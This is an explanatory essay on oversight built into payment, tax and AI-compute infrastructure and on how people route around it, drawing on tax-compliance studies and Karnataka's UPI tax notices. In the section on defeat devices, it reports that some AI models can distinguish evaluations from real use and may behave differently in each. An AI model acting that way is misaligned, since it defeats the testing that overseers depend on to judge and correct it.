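# Oversight Built into Infrastructure and the Incentive to Route Around It

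## What does it mean to build oversight into infrastructure?

Embedded oversight is monitoring that works through a system people already use, so that using the system produces the record. When a shop takes a card payment, the card company logs the sale. When an employer runs its payroll, the software works out each worker's tax and sends the figures to the tax authority. Governments have built such monitoring into payment networks, electronic invoices, engine software and financial exchanges, and researchers have proposed something similar for the chips, data centres and models of artificial intelligence (AI). Each of these is a monitored channel, a route on which activity leaves a record. People who don't want to leave a record can look for another route, or stay on the channel and corrupt the record. How much the monitoring achieves depends on how many people do either.

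### Forms, inspectors and built-in records

Regulators have traditionally found out what people do by asking them, as with a tax return, or by sending someone to look. *Tax Administration 3.0* (2020), a discussion paper from the OECD's forum of tax authorities, describes the weaknesses of both methods. Self-reporting depends on taxpayers' honesty and care, and many who mean well still make mistakes. Audits examine past conduct, are expensive and may not change long-term behaviour. The paper proposes moving taxation into taxpayers' "natural systems", meaning the payroll, accounting and payment software they would use anyway.

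Payroll tax already works like this in many countries. The employer deducts the tax before paying the wage, and in simple cases the employee has nothing to decide. But the employer can still pass the money on late, or pass on too little. Embedded oversight changes where a regulator has to trust someone, but seldom removes the need for trust altogether. The OECD expects that cheating would take deliberate and burdensome extra work, whereas today it may only take leaving a line blank on a form.

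The nearest established term is "embedded supervision", which comes from finance. In *Embedded supervision*, a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks), Auer (2019) proposed that supervisors check compliance by reading a market's ledger directly. Suppose a bank holds tokens, which are digital claims on assets, on a ledger that many parties maintain together. The supervisor's software could add up the bank's holdings, apply the legal risk weights and check whether the bank has enough capital, without the bank having to file a report.

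Some of the conditions Auer attached to the idea also matter well outside finance. A ledger can show who holds the token for a house, but a land registry and a legal system have to tie that token to the house. Supervision through the ledger also gives a firm whose holdings break the rules a reason to tamper with it. Auer would make the parties who verify transactions put up capital, which they lose if anyone reverses a transaction. Once supervisors start to rely on the ledger, that capital has to increase until bribing the verifiers would cost a firm more than it could gain.

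### Why regulators like it

Building such a system takes money and years, both for the authority and for the businesses that must connect to it. Once it runs, each additional transaction costs almost nothing to process, whereas each additional audit takes more of an examiner's time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, shows how scarce that time has become. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, randomly selected about 45,000 returns to audit for 2001. It now plans to sample about 4,000 a year, citing declining resources. The audits are also slow, and the IRS did not publish its estimate of the tax lost in 2014–2016 until October 2022.

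An embedded record can arrive within seconds and covers everyone on the channel. Nobody has to remember to send it, which helps because much non-compliance is probably accidental. The IRS cannot say how much of the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time, comes from fraud rather than confusion or carelessness.

The IRS also provides the most striking figures in favour of built-in reporting. Americans misreport about 1 percent of their income where third parties, such as employers, report it to the IRS in detail. They misreport about 55 percent where there is little or no third-party reporting, as with the earnings of plumbers and other sole proprietors. The difference cannot all be credited to monitoring, because the 1 percent applies to income such as wages, where the employer also withholds the tax, and people who work for themselves may differ from people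 who take a job. The IRS also scales up its audit results to allow for income that examiners missed, which raised its estimate of the tax lost on sole proprietors' income from $34 billion to $80 billion a year. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that later figures mostly assume that compliance has not changed, so the behaviour they reflect is a decade old.

### Five responses

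A better test is to introduce reporting for people whose work stays the same. The United States came close to doing this in 2011, when payment companies began sending the IRS each business's card sales on Form 1099-K. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins, Hoopes and colleagues, 2017) found a fairly small effect overall. The effect was much larger among sole proprietors who declared receipts equal to or slightly above the total on the form, a sign that they were using it to decide what to declare. Of this group, 30 percent filed a return with business income for the first time, and those who already filed raised their declared receipts by up to 24 percent. They also declared higher expenses, which largely cancelled the increase.

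This is offsetting, which means complying on a figure that someone checks and misreporting one that nobody checks. For example, a café owner might report every card sale but overstate what they spent on coffee beans. Some of the extra expenses in the American data may have been genuine costs that owners had never bothered to claim while they were hiding sales.

Exit means moving an activity, lawfully or not, to a channel that nobody monitors. A common example is a plumber who offers a lower price for cash. The OECD describes a less obvious case, in which people move from salaried jobs, where the employer withholds tax, to work through online platforms, where authorities see less of what they earn. Many of them may not be thinking about tax when they switch, but the authorities still lose sight of the income.

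A monitor that receives false input still works as designed, but on untrue data. For example, a trader can issue a correct-looking electronic invoice for a sale that never happened, and the supposed buyer can use it to claim back tax. The invoice system records the document accurately. The problem is the gap between the record and what it describes, which Auer saw between a token and the house it represents.

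A defeat device is a part or program that a manufacturer builds into a product to make it comply under test conditions but not in ordinary use, much as some drivers slow down only for speed cameras. An AI product may react to a test without its maker having planned it. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international review of AI science, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and may behave differently in each.

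Structuring means splitting an activity into pieces that each fall below a reporting threshold. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so a customer with $25,000 may deposit it in smaller amounts. Each deposit is legal on its own, but splitting the money to avoid the report is a crime.

Leakage is the share of a rule's intended effect lost to exit, offsetting, false input or structuring. It is hard to measure from inside the system. Exit may show up as a fall in recorded activity, though such a fall can have other causes. Offsetting, false input and structuring all produce records that look like compliance, so a regulator who judges the system by those records will think it is working. Slemrod and colleagues detected the offsetting only because they looked at expenses as well as receipts.

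### Evasion, avoidance and leaving the market

Only some of these responses break the law. Evasion means breaking a rule that applies, usually with some concealment. Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that the rule applies less or not at all. People can also leave the market by no longer selling or by moving the business to another country.

A builder who dislikes a new duty to issue electronic invoices can evade the duty by taking cash and hiding it. If the duty starts at a certain turnover, she can avoid it by turning down jobs in December to stay below that threshold. She can also leave the trade by retiring early.

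An authority can respond to the hidden cash with better detection or heavier penalties. Neither will affect the builder who turns down work, because she has nothing to hide. To change her behavior, the authority would have to redraw the rule, perhaps with a lower threshold or one that phases in. When people leave, the authority first has to decide whether that is a problem. A regulator trying to eliminate a dangerous product will welcome sellers giving up, but a finance ministry will lose taxes it wanted to collect. If the activity has only moved abroad, the remedy is to make the rule at home cheaper to comply with or to reach an agreement with the other government.

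Official statistics blur these distinctions. The US tax gap includes honest mistakes, which inflates it as a measure of deliberate cheating. It also excludes lawful avoidance by definition, as GAO points out, so it misses part of the lost revenue.

The same distinction between avoidance and evasion applies to AI. If legal duties begin at a certain model size, a company avoids them by training a slightly smaller model to stay below the threshold, and evades them by misstating its model's size.

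### The AI terms

An AI chip is a processor that performs many calculations at once. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which companies such as Nvidia design. Google has its own kind, the tensor processing unit. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for lawmakers from a US congressional commission on China, defines a data centre as a large facility that houses thousands of specialised chips with their servers and networks. Developers who don't own a data centre can pay to use someone else's chips over a network, which is called cloud rental. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

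In a training run, a developer passes data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, cites the same international review in reporting that the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

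That is a hundred million billion billion operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of recent years, performs about a thousand trillion operations a second in a number format that developers often use for training. One H100 running at full speed would need more than 3,000 years. A hundred thousand of them would need about twelve days, and longer in practice, since no training run keeps every chip fully busy. Legislators use totals like this to set compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which legal duties apply.

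If customers can reach a deployed model only through the developer's app or programming interface, the developer can log every request. If the developer instead publishes the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with the necessary hardware can run it without the developer seeing how they use it.

Compute looks easy to monitor because it is physical and countable, and because few firms make it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that nobody can buy and run the tens of thousands of chips an advanced model needs without being noticed. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants that made advanced chips in 2023.

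Cloud rental also suits embedded oversight, because the operator of a data centre already knows how many chips a customer uses, which type, and when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. A model that serves the public needs constant traffic, while a training run mostly reads data stored on site, so Heim and colleagues think an operator could often tell the two apart without seeing the customer's data. They concede, however, that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the amount of compute that any given ability requires, and that some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, under a thousandth of 10²⁶.

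### Shopkeepers, companies and states

Much of the evidence on how people respond to embedded oversight concerns taxpayers, carmakers and traders. The ways they got around oversight are worth looking for in AI, but the percentages from those cases probably do not apply to AI, because the parties differ so much in number, resources and motive.

About 21.5 million Americans a year reported income as sole proprietors in the data GAO analysed. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An authority overseeing millions of sole proprietors can audit a random sample and infer the rest. An authority overseeing five companies can watch each one, which is easier in some ways, but each company has lawyers, engineers and political access that no café owner has, and some design their own chips.

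The motives for evading oversight vary. A shopkeeper who hides sales wants to keep the tax. A carmaker may want to sell an engine without paying for a cleaner one, and a trader may care more about hiding a position from rivals than from the regulator. AI companies compete and guard their methods, but they sometimes volunteer information about their scale. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its computing capacity drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A government that treats AI as a matter of national security can build data centres outside any commercial channel, order its companies to keep quiet or change its own law, and a foreign regulator has few ways to punish it.

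The consequences of a miss also differ. The OECD guesses that its members' tax authorities fail to collect, on average, between 5 and 10 percent of what people owe, but those governments still pay their bills. A rule meant to stop a single dangerous training run fails completely if it misses that run.

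## When does it pay to route around monitoring?

Someone who leaves a monitored channel gives up what it offered and risks discovery elsewhere. Economists usually analyse such choices with Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo's 1972 model of tax evasion, in which a dishonest tax return is a gamble that a taxpayer takes if it looks better than paying in full.

### A tax return as a gamble

Suppose a taxpayer has income y and owes tax T on it. By hiding some of the income she avoids an amount of tax t. With probability p the tax authority catches her, and then she pays t after all, plus a fine f that grows with the amount she hid. She ends up with y − T + t if she gets away with it and y − T − f if she doesn't. She hides whatever amount gives the highest value of

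(1 − p) · U(y − T + t) + p · U(y − T − f)

U is her utility, the value she gets from money. Allingham and Sandmo assumed that each extra pound is worth a little less to her than the one before, so she dislikes risk. Measured in money, her average gain from hiding income is t − p(t + f). If that is positive, she hides at least something, and her dislike of risk determines how much.

Most people in rich countries pay most of their tax, even though real fines look far too small to deter evasion on these terms. In Norway the regular penalty in 2014 was 30 percent of the tax evaded, according to *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* (Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle, 2018). With a fine that size, hiding income pays on average unless the chance of detection exceeds 77 percent, and no authority audits close to that share of its taxpayers. Much of the explanation for why people still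 pay is that p is the chance that the authority notices a particular piece of missing income, not the audit rate. That chance depends heavily on the channel through which the income arrived.

### Adding a second channel

Imagine a shop that can take payment by card, where the tax authority sees every sale, or in cash, where it sees very little. Assume for now that card sales leave no room for cheating. Giving up cards costs the shop an amount c, which includes the customers who carry no cash and the bank loan that requires a record of turnover. Exit pays when

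t − p(t + f) > c

where p is now the chance of detection outside the monitored channel. If the tax avoided is 10, the fine is 10 and p is 0.1, the gain is 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 8. The shop leaves unless leaving costs it at least 8. If p rises to 0.3 the gain falls to 4, and at 0.5 it disappears.

An authority can therefore keep shops on the channel by enforcing the law better outside it or by making the channel more useful. Closer surveillance of the channel may drive shops away. If a shop used to understate its card sales, monitoring raises t, because leaving now saves tax that the shop previously evaded without leaving. Offsetting, which researchers have measured in the United States and Ecuador, lowers t again and gives the shop less reason to leave.

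Gordon and Li (2008) derived a special case of this condition in *Tax Structures in Developing Countries*. They assumed that a government sees nothing of a firm that deals only in cash, so p is zero, and that using banks raises a firm's output by a fraction a. The firm then stays with its bank only if the sales tax rate is below a/(1 + a). A firm that would sell 100 in cash and 125 with a bank will accept a rate of up to 20 percent, because 20 percent of 125 is the 25 it gained. If the rate is higher, the firm stops using the bank and the government collects nothing from it.

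Gordon and Li offer this as a reason poor countries collect less tax. The top rates of value-added tax in their data are similar, averaging 14.7 percent in poorer countries and 16.2 percent in richer ones, but firms in poorer countries gain less from using banks, so more of them do without. They cite estimates that the informal economy averages about 15 percent of GDP in OECD countries, compared with a median of 37 percent in developing ones. In their model, governments also have some reason to tolerate inflation, because it erodes the cash that unmonitored firms hold. Poor countries differ from rich ones in many other ways, so none of this proves that bank records are the cause.

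### How many can leave before the gain is gone

The cost of leaving varies between firms, so a reform usually drives out some but not all of them. In the example, every firm with c below 8 leaves when p is 0.1, but only those with c below 4 leave when p is 0.3.

Suppose that firms declare 50 percent of their sales before monitoring begins. Afterwards those who stay declare 90 percent, and those who leave declare 20 percent. If a share x leaves, firms as a whole declare

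90(1 − x) + 20x = 90 − 70x percent of their sales.

If 20 percent of firms leave the channel, the total share of sales declared is 76 percent, a large improvement. If 40 percent leave, it is 62 percent. Once about 57 percent have left (40 divided by 70), the total is back at 50 percent and there is no gain from the reform. If more firms leave, the authority loses revenue, even though the reform looks successful because the firms still on the channel declare 90 percent of their sales.

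These percentages are invented, but the formula shows what an authority would have to find out. The share x refers to sales, not firms, so if two thirds of firms leave but make only a third of all sales, firms together still declare about 67 percent. If the stayers offset their higher declared sales by inflating expenses, and their 90 percent yields only as much tax as 70 percent would with honest expenses, the gain disappears when 40 percent of sales leave instead of 57. The authority and the firms also have to pay for the system, so the real break-even point is lower than the formula suggests.

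### The Danish audits

Some of the best evidence on how much evasion depends on the channel comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

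The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put evasion at 0.3 percent of the income that third parties report and 37 percent of the income that only the taxpayer reports. The published article puts the second figure at 41.6 percent. Third parties report about 95 percent of all income in Denmark, so even at the higher rate, overall evasion is only around 2 percent of income.

Earlier audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties report. That fits the two-channel condition. A letter makes detection seem more likely, which matters only where detection did not already seem almost certain. The results also partly answer the question in the title. Danes are unable to cheat on most of their income, but they are not unusually unwilling to cheat, since they failed to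 declare more than a third of the income they could easily hide.

The American figures on misreporting don't show whether plumbers and wage earners report differently because they are different kinds of people. A laboratory experiment can remove that difference. In *Bearing the Burden*, Kotakorpi, Nurminen and Miettinen set up a market in which sellers had to report their sales for tax. When nobody else reported, 28 percent of sellers told the truth. When buyers also reported, 88 percent of sellers did, but this fell to 64 percent when reporting was costly for buyers.

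The Danish figure of 0.3 percent is a minimum because it counts only the evasion that auditors found. They worked largely from documents, and Kleven and his co-authors acknowledged that such audits seldom uncover wages that an employer pays in cash and neither side reports.

### Why a second report works, and how collusion defeats it

An employer and an employee both tell the tax authority what the employee earned, and a mismatch can trigger an audit. If the two agree on a false figure, their reports match and the check finds nothing wrong. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) models how long such an agreement could last. It starts with a firm whose employees can all promise never to reveal the agreement, so the firm reports no wages and pays no tax.

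Real employees can't make that promise credibly. One may fall out with the boss, another may have scruples, and a third may show an inspector the wrong set of books by mistake. Let ε be the chance that any one employee gives the firm away, and N the number of employees. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

This probability replaces p in Allingham and Sandmo's gamble. If ε is 1 percent, a firm with ten employees has about a 10 percent chance of exposure, and a firm with a hundred has a 63 percent chance. When the fine equals the tax evaded, cheating stops paying at a 50 percent chance of exposure, which a firm reaches at 69 employees. With Norway's 30 percent penalty, it would need 146 employees. Low fines and few audits can therefore be enough to deter large employers, if they keep accurate books that many people see. These calculations assume that each employee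 decides independently, which is doubtful in a family-run restaurant, for example.

A large firm can also limit who knows about its cheating. If employees know only about their own pay, the best strategy in the model is to cheat on behalf of a few of the highest earners. That group stays the same size as the firm grows, so the share of pay that escapes tax shrinks towards zero. Kleven and his co-authors think big companies do something similar in practice when they hide profits in illegal tax shelters that only a handful of accountants understand. An organisation's size offers little protection against such a scheme, because only a few people have to know about it.

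The theory was tested in Norway, in a setting where collusion seemed most likely. Employers there withhold tax and report every wage, and the tax authority uses those reports to fill in employees' returns. Neither side can easily cheat without the other noticing, but both can gain by hiding wages together. In 2014 the combined tax on an extra krone of wages was as high as 47.2 percent, compared with 27 percent on profit, so hiding the wage saved money even though the employer could no longer deduct it. A firm that paid the wage out of hidden cash sales also avoided the profit tax.

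Inspectors who found an undeclared worker used to hear that he had just started. In one series of Danish inspections in 2004, a third of unregistered employees said it was their first day. From 2014 Norway required restaurants, hairdressers, beauticians and car repair and car care firms to keep a register of everyone present. The tax authority and the researchers then randomly assigned 2,462 of these firms to receive unannounced visits or not. Firms assigned to receive visits later reported 18 percent more in wages and 22 percent more employees than the others, with larger effects in small firms. The authority had chosen trades in which it thought evasion was easy, so the 18 percent is weak evidence about the wider economy.

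Collusion can also be partial. In *Payments Under the Table*, Feinmann, Hsu Rocha and Lauletta surveyed formal employees in Brazil, and a quarter admitted to receiving about 20 percent of their wages off the books. The researchers estimate the loss at 4.7 percent of taxes on labour income. These workers are on the payroll, but their wage records leave out part of what they earn.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

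Some people won't take the gamble even when they could expect to profit. More than a quarter of the laboratory sellers reported honestly when only their own word counted, and Kotakorpi and colleagues found that the results fit a model in which lying has a cost that varies from person to person. This cost adds to c, and it may be greater when cheating takes two people, because one of them has to suggest it. Bjørneby and colleagues cite one laboratory experiment in which social norms deterred joint evasion more than solitary evasion. They also cite a theoretical argument that heavier penalties could make collusion last longer, because they give people more to lose by confessing.

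The condition for exit also assumes that the tax is all an honest business loses by staying. A trader may fear that officials will use her sales records to demand bribes or audit her repeatedly. If she expects this harassment to cost her h, she leaves when t − p(t + f) + h is greater than c. With t and f at 10 and p at 0.6, she would lose 2 on average from evasion alone. If h is 5 and leaving costs 2, she still leaves, because −2 + 5 is greater than 2. A bigger fine might keep her on the channel, but it would punish someone who mainly wanted to avoid the officials. Restricting what officials can do with the records would address the harassment itself.

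No one knows the true value of p, either. After an audit, some people conclude that the authority has singled them out, and become more careful. Others conclude it won't be back for years, which researchers call the bomb crater effect. Random audits have generally made individuals more compliant, but Bjørneby and colleagues cite two studies in which companies became more aggressive. In another study, people cleared by an audit became less compliant, perhaps because they learned how little an auditor checks.

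Leaving often has a one-off cost, such as setting up a second set of books or finding suppliers who take cash. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory, separates the decision whether to evade from the decision how much to evade, and a one-off cost affects the first. A shop that gains 4 a week from cash needs almost two years to recover an outlay of 400, so it may tolerate a lot of monitoring before it leaves. Once it has paid, though, relaxing the rules a little may not bring it back. Firms that already do some trade in cash can leave cheaply and will probably leave first.

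In a large company, the person who decides to cheat may not be the one who pays the penalty. *Corporate Tax Evasion with Agency Costs* (Crocker and Slemrod, 2004) cites a 2001 survey of tax departments in American manufacturing. The survey found that 86 percent were judged partly by the savings or other value they provided, and 63 percent of that group said the measure affected staff pay. Suppose a company avoids 10 in tax, with a 0.6 chance of being caught and having to pay the tax plus a fine of 10. The company loses 2 on average, but a tax manager who keeps a bonus of 1 for the saving and pays none of the fine still gains.

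Shareholders could rewrite the bonus, but the manager knows better than they do which deductions are legal, so the pay contract will be imperfect. Crocker and Slemrod show that a fine on the manager therefore deters more than a fine on the company, which affects the manager only through that contract. In the example, a personal fine of 2 would have an expected cost of 1.2, which would outweigh the bonus unless the company raised the bonus to compensate.

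Some evidence for this comes from American states. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Criminal Penalties on Officers Can Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2019) describes research which found that companies avoid less state income tax where officers face longer maximum prison terms, and where overly aggressive tax reporting is a felony rather than a misdemeanour. States that threaten officers with prison may also be stricter with companies in other ways, and the researchers treat the maximum sentence partly as a sign of a state's attitude.

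## Do sellers return to cash when digital payments are monitored?

In July 2025 vendors in Bengaluru, the capital of India's Karnataka state, began putting up signs that read "No UPI, only cash". UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, is an instant-payment system India launched in 2016. A customer scans a printed code with a phone, and the money moves between bank accounts at no charge to the seller. Takshashila Institution's *No UPI, Only Cash* recounts that the government promoted UPI heavily and that even tea stalls and vegetable carts took it up. The vendors began refusing it because the state's tax officials had started to examine the payment records.

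### Karnataka's tax notices

Indian sellers must register for the goods and services tax (GST) once their yearly turnover passes 4 million rupees (about $46,000) for goods or 2 million for services. Karnataka's Commercial Taxes Department obtained UPI records for the financial years 2021–22 to 2024–25 and searched them for unregistered sellers above those limits. In July, its commissioner said it had identified 14,000 cases, according to A2Z Taxcorp's *Karnataka's GST evasion notices prompt shopkeepers to turn down UPI payments*.

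Reports differ on how many of these sellers received a notice. On 23 July The Week's *GST notices based on UPI transaction Traders on warpath* put the number at nearly 6,000, while The News Minute reported nearly 9,000. Some newspapers gave 14,000, probably confusing the sellers the department had identified with those it had sent notices.

The signs had appeared by 16 July. Singh's *Cash makes a comeback in Bengaluru as vendors ditch UPI* reports that vendors feared harassment by tax officials and eviction from their pitches as well as the tax itself. On 17 July the Commercial Taxes department urged them to keep accepting UPI. According to The Week's *Commercial Taxes dept urges traders not to stop receiving payments through UPI*, the department pointed out that GST applies to payment in any form, so refusing UPI would not free anyone from the tax.

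That was correct, but it explained what the vendors owed, when they were worried about what the department could find out. A joint commissioner conceded that the department could not identify every unregistered trader individually and so had turned to UPI data. She also stressed that the notices were not final demands, and that officials would drop a case if the trader gave a convincing explanation.

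Trade associations called for a boycott of UPI and a strike on 25 July. On 23 July, Karnataka's chief minister, Siddaramaiah, promised not to pursue old arrears if the traders registered and paid GST from then on. They agreed to call off the strike, according to The Week's *GST notice row Won't pursue cases 2-3 years old assures CM* (2025). The tax department already had four years of records, so switching to cash could hide only future sales. The waiver didn't remove that option for vendors who didn't intend to register.

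### Sellers who owed nothing

One of the notices went to Shankargouda, who runs a small vegetable stall in the town of Haveri. According to the notice, his bank account had received 16.3 million rupees through UPI over four years, an average of slightly more than the 4 million limit a year. But fresh vegetables are exempt from GST, and he told reporters that he already filed income tax returns. The notice was for 2.9 million rupees, according to Takshashila Institution. That is 18 percent of his receipts, which was also India's standard GST rate, so it looks as if somebody applied the rate to everything that had entered the account.

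Other traders complained that the notices counted loans and personal transfers as sales, according to Deccan Herald's *Siddaramaiah waives old GST dues of small traders*. Suppose a stallholder sells goods worth 3.5 million rupees a year and her brother lends her 600,000 through UPI. She is below the limit, but her account makes her appear to be above it. If he lends her the money in cash, nobody asks about it. The cost of harassment in the exit condition therefore gives her a reason to leave UPI even though she has no tax to hide.

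Fear also spread to people well below the limit. A roadside shopkeeper named Shankar said he made about 3,000 rupees a day and had stopped using UPI because he could not take any more stress over tax. If that figure is his sales, they come to about 1.1 million rupees a year, roughly a quarter of the limit for goods.

UPI records show how much money a vendor received but not what it was for, so the department asked vendors to prove that their goods were exempt. That is hard for someone who sells tomatoes without issuing receipts. The trade activist Sajjanraj Mehta accepted that the department was entitled to use the data but objected to the lack of warning. The Takshashila Institution suggests that officials screen out exempt trades before sending notices, and that payment apps alert sellers whose revenue approaches the limit. Either measure would have been a small burden compared with the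 harm of frightening vendors away from a system that the government had spent years persuading them to join.

### How many vendors left?

Free Press Journal's *Bengaluru Street Vendors Shun UPI After GST Notices* reported that small traders and street vendors in the city had "almost stopped" taking UPI. Mehta, however, noticed only some vendors in markets and grocery stores returning to cash, while digital payments held steady where customers were used to them. Sudhakar Sheenappa Shetty, a Bengaluru shopkeeper who had received a notice, kept accepting UPI because his customers wanted it. The tax commissioner argued that if one trader refuses UPI, another will accept it.

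National totals show no sign of a retreat from digital payments. Indians made 19.47 billion UPI payments in July 2025 and 20.01 billion in August, according to The Week's *UPI transactions cross 20 bn mark in volume terms in Aug* (2025). A year later the monthly figure had reached 24.51 billion (Outlook Business, 2026).

Karnataka's share of UPI payments fell by 22 percent, from 7.06 percent in April 2025 to 5.48 percent in July, according to Outlook Business' *UPI Transactions by State*. Over the same months, Maharashtra's share fell by 26 percent and Uttar Pradesh's by 21 percent, though neither state had sent the notices. The most likely explanation is a change in how many payments the statistics assign to any state, rather than a mass exit from UPI. Srinivasan and Mahadevan (2025), in *From Digital Reach to digital depth*, note that the state figures for June covered only about 55 percent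 of UPI payments.

Even perfect state totals might not show that sellers had left UPI. If all 14,000 sellers had stopped using it, and each had been taking 4 million rupees a year through it, UPI payments would have fallen by about 4.7 billion rupees a month. That is about a third of one percent of the around 1.4 trillion rupees in UPI payments that the July statistics attribute to Karnataka. The fall would be larger if the sellers were bigger or if many smaller ones also left, but ordinary monthly variation could still hide it.

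SBI Research, the research arm of the State Bank of India, looked for the effect in cash withdrawals instead. Its paper *The puzzle of Currency in Circulation (CiC) at all time high* (2026) compares Karnataka districts where ATM withdrawals were already above the state average with districts where they were below it. After the notices, monthly withdrawals rose by 370 million rupees more in the first group than in the second. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7.5 percent of the time if nothing had changed. SBI Research found smaller gaps in West Bengal and Kerala and suggests that news of the notices had spread to those states.

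The comparison is weak evidence because the gap in rupees between districts can grow even when withdrawals rise at the same rate everywhere. Suppose withdrawals rise by 10 percent in every district during the autumn festivals. A district that normally withdraws 5 billion rupees gains 500 million, and one that normally withdraws 1 billion gains 100 million, so the gap grows by 400 million even if tax notices have no effect. The bank's own table also contains evidence against a return to cash. The bank estimates that the average cash machine in Karnataka dispensed 17.0 million rupees a month from April to December 2025, down from 17.9 million in the previous financial year.

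The growing amount of cash in India is also a poor guide to how people pay for small purchases such as vegetables. *In the age of UPI, cash still going strong* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the amount rose by 12.5 percent in the year to August 2026, but Business Today (2026) reported that cash-machine withdrawals were falling. One commentator it quoted thought people might be withdrawing larger sums at bank branches, for purchases such as property. Notes of 500 rupees make up 86 percent of the value of India's cash, whereas 86 percent of UPI payments to merchants are for less than 500 rupees.

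Some vendors left UPI, at least for a while, but none of these figures shows a large or lasting exit. A better test would compare the UPI receipts of sellers just above and just below the limits over time. Karnataka's tax department could probably run this test with the kind of records it has already obtained.

### Uruguay paid customers to use cards

Uruguay gave customers an incentive to pay electronically. From 1 August 2014, it cut value-added tax (VAT) by 4 percentage points on debit card purchases of up to about $500 and by 2 points on most other electronic payments. Shoppers received the discount at the till. Card companies already reported every sale to the tax authority, which compared the totals with shops' tax returns.

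*Electronic Payment Technology and Tax Compliance* (Brockmeyer and Sáenz Somarriba, 2025) combined the card records with firms' VAT returns. The number of card payments rose by 50 percent as soon as the discount began, and their total value rose by almost 30 percent. When the government reduced the discount a year later, card use did not fall.

The researchers compared retailers with wholesalers, who sell mostly to other firms and so were little affected by the discount, to see whether shops also declared more. The two groups' declared sales moved in parallel both before and after the reform. Retailers' declared sales rose 3.2 percent more than wholesalers', a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the VAT retailers owed did not detectably change. The discounts cost the government about 1.5 percent of its VAT revenue.

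Part of the explanation is that the payments moved to shops that already took cards. Those shops installed more machines, but the number of firms with at least one machine grew no faster than before. Brockmeyer and Sáenz Somarriba also found that firms declared more VAT after getting their first machine, so a shop with a lot of undeclared sales had a reason not to get one. A shop may also get a machine because business is improving, which would raise its VAT anyway. The government had offered to pay the full rent on the machines, about $10 a month, but within two years only 6.5 percent of eligible retailers had accepted, and most of the firms that took the subsidy had used a card machine before.

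The remaining explanation is that a shop's card sales can grow a lot without forcing it to declare more. A shop has to declare at least its card sales, because anything lower would contradict the card company's report. Before the reform, card payments averaged 25 percent of the sales declared by firms with card machines. Suppose a shop sells 130, declares 100 and receives 25 by card. If its card sales rise by 30 percent, they reach 32.5, still far below the 100 it already declares, so it can go on hiding the other 30. Its card sales would have to quadruple before the tax authority's check made it declare more.

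Monitored payments in Uruguay thus grew without capturing the sales that shops were hiding. The study doesn't show what happens when monitoring is new, since card companies were already reporting to the tax authority before the discounts began. But reporting did not stop card acceptance from spreading, as the number of firms with card machines rose steadily throughout. Brockmeyer and Sáenz Somarriba think that much larger payments to firms, or a legal duty to accept cards, might bring in the remaining firms. They cite research from Mexico, where shops adopted card machines after the government gave debit cards to a million households. Mexico's tax authority could see a shop's card records only during an audit, which may have made shops less worried about using the machines.

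### What the American card records can't show

Form 1099-K, which reports card sales to the IRS, should be a good test of whether sellers abandon a payment method once it is monitored, because businesses in the United States were already accepting cards when the form was introduced. The form also covered payments through networks such as PayPal, but only if a seller received more than $20,000 in over 200 transactions a year.

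*Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* finds that sole proprietors reported most of their extra offsetting expenses under "Other Expenses" on their tax returns. Sellers who had not filed in previous years were also much more likely to declare expenses exactly equal to their receipts, leaving no profit to tax.

About 10 percent of the sole proprietors who received the form declared receipts within 5 percent of its total. That may be accurate for a business that sells only online, but it is less plausible for a shop that also takes cash. Even true card sales seldom match the form's total exactly, because the total can include sales tax and purchases that customers later returned.

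Slemrod and his co-authors acknowledge that some firms may have stopped taking cards, offered discounts for cash or kept below the reporting thresholds, and that their data gave them little ability to detect this. A café that stopped accepting cards before 2011 would look the same in those records as one that had never accepted them. We therefore can't infer from the form's small overall effect how many businesses avoided reporting. Only about 5 percent of sole proprietors received the form in its first year, so its overall effect would have been limited even if no business had avoided reporting.

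### When India cancelled its banknotes

On 8 November 2016 India's government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, about 86 percent of the country's cash by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. For some months cash was too scarce for many sellers to return to it easily. Satadru Das and colleagues, whose research Brockmeyer and Sáenz Somarriba summarise, found that firms reported significantly higher taxable sales as a result, and probably owed more tax.

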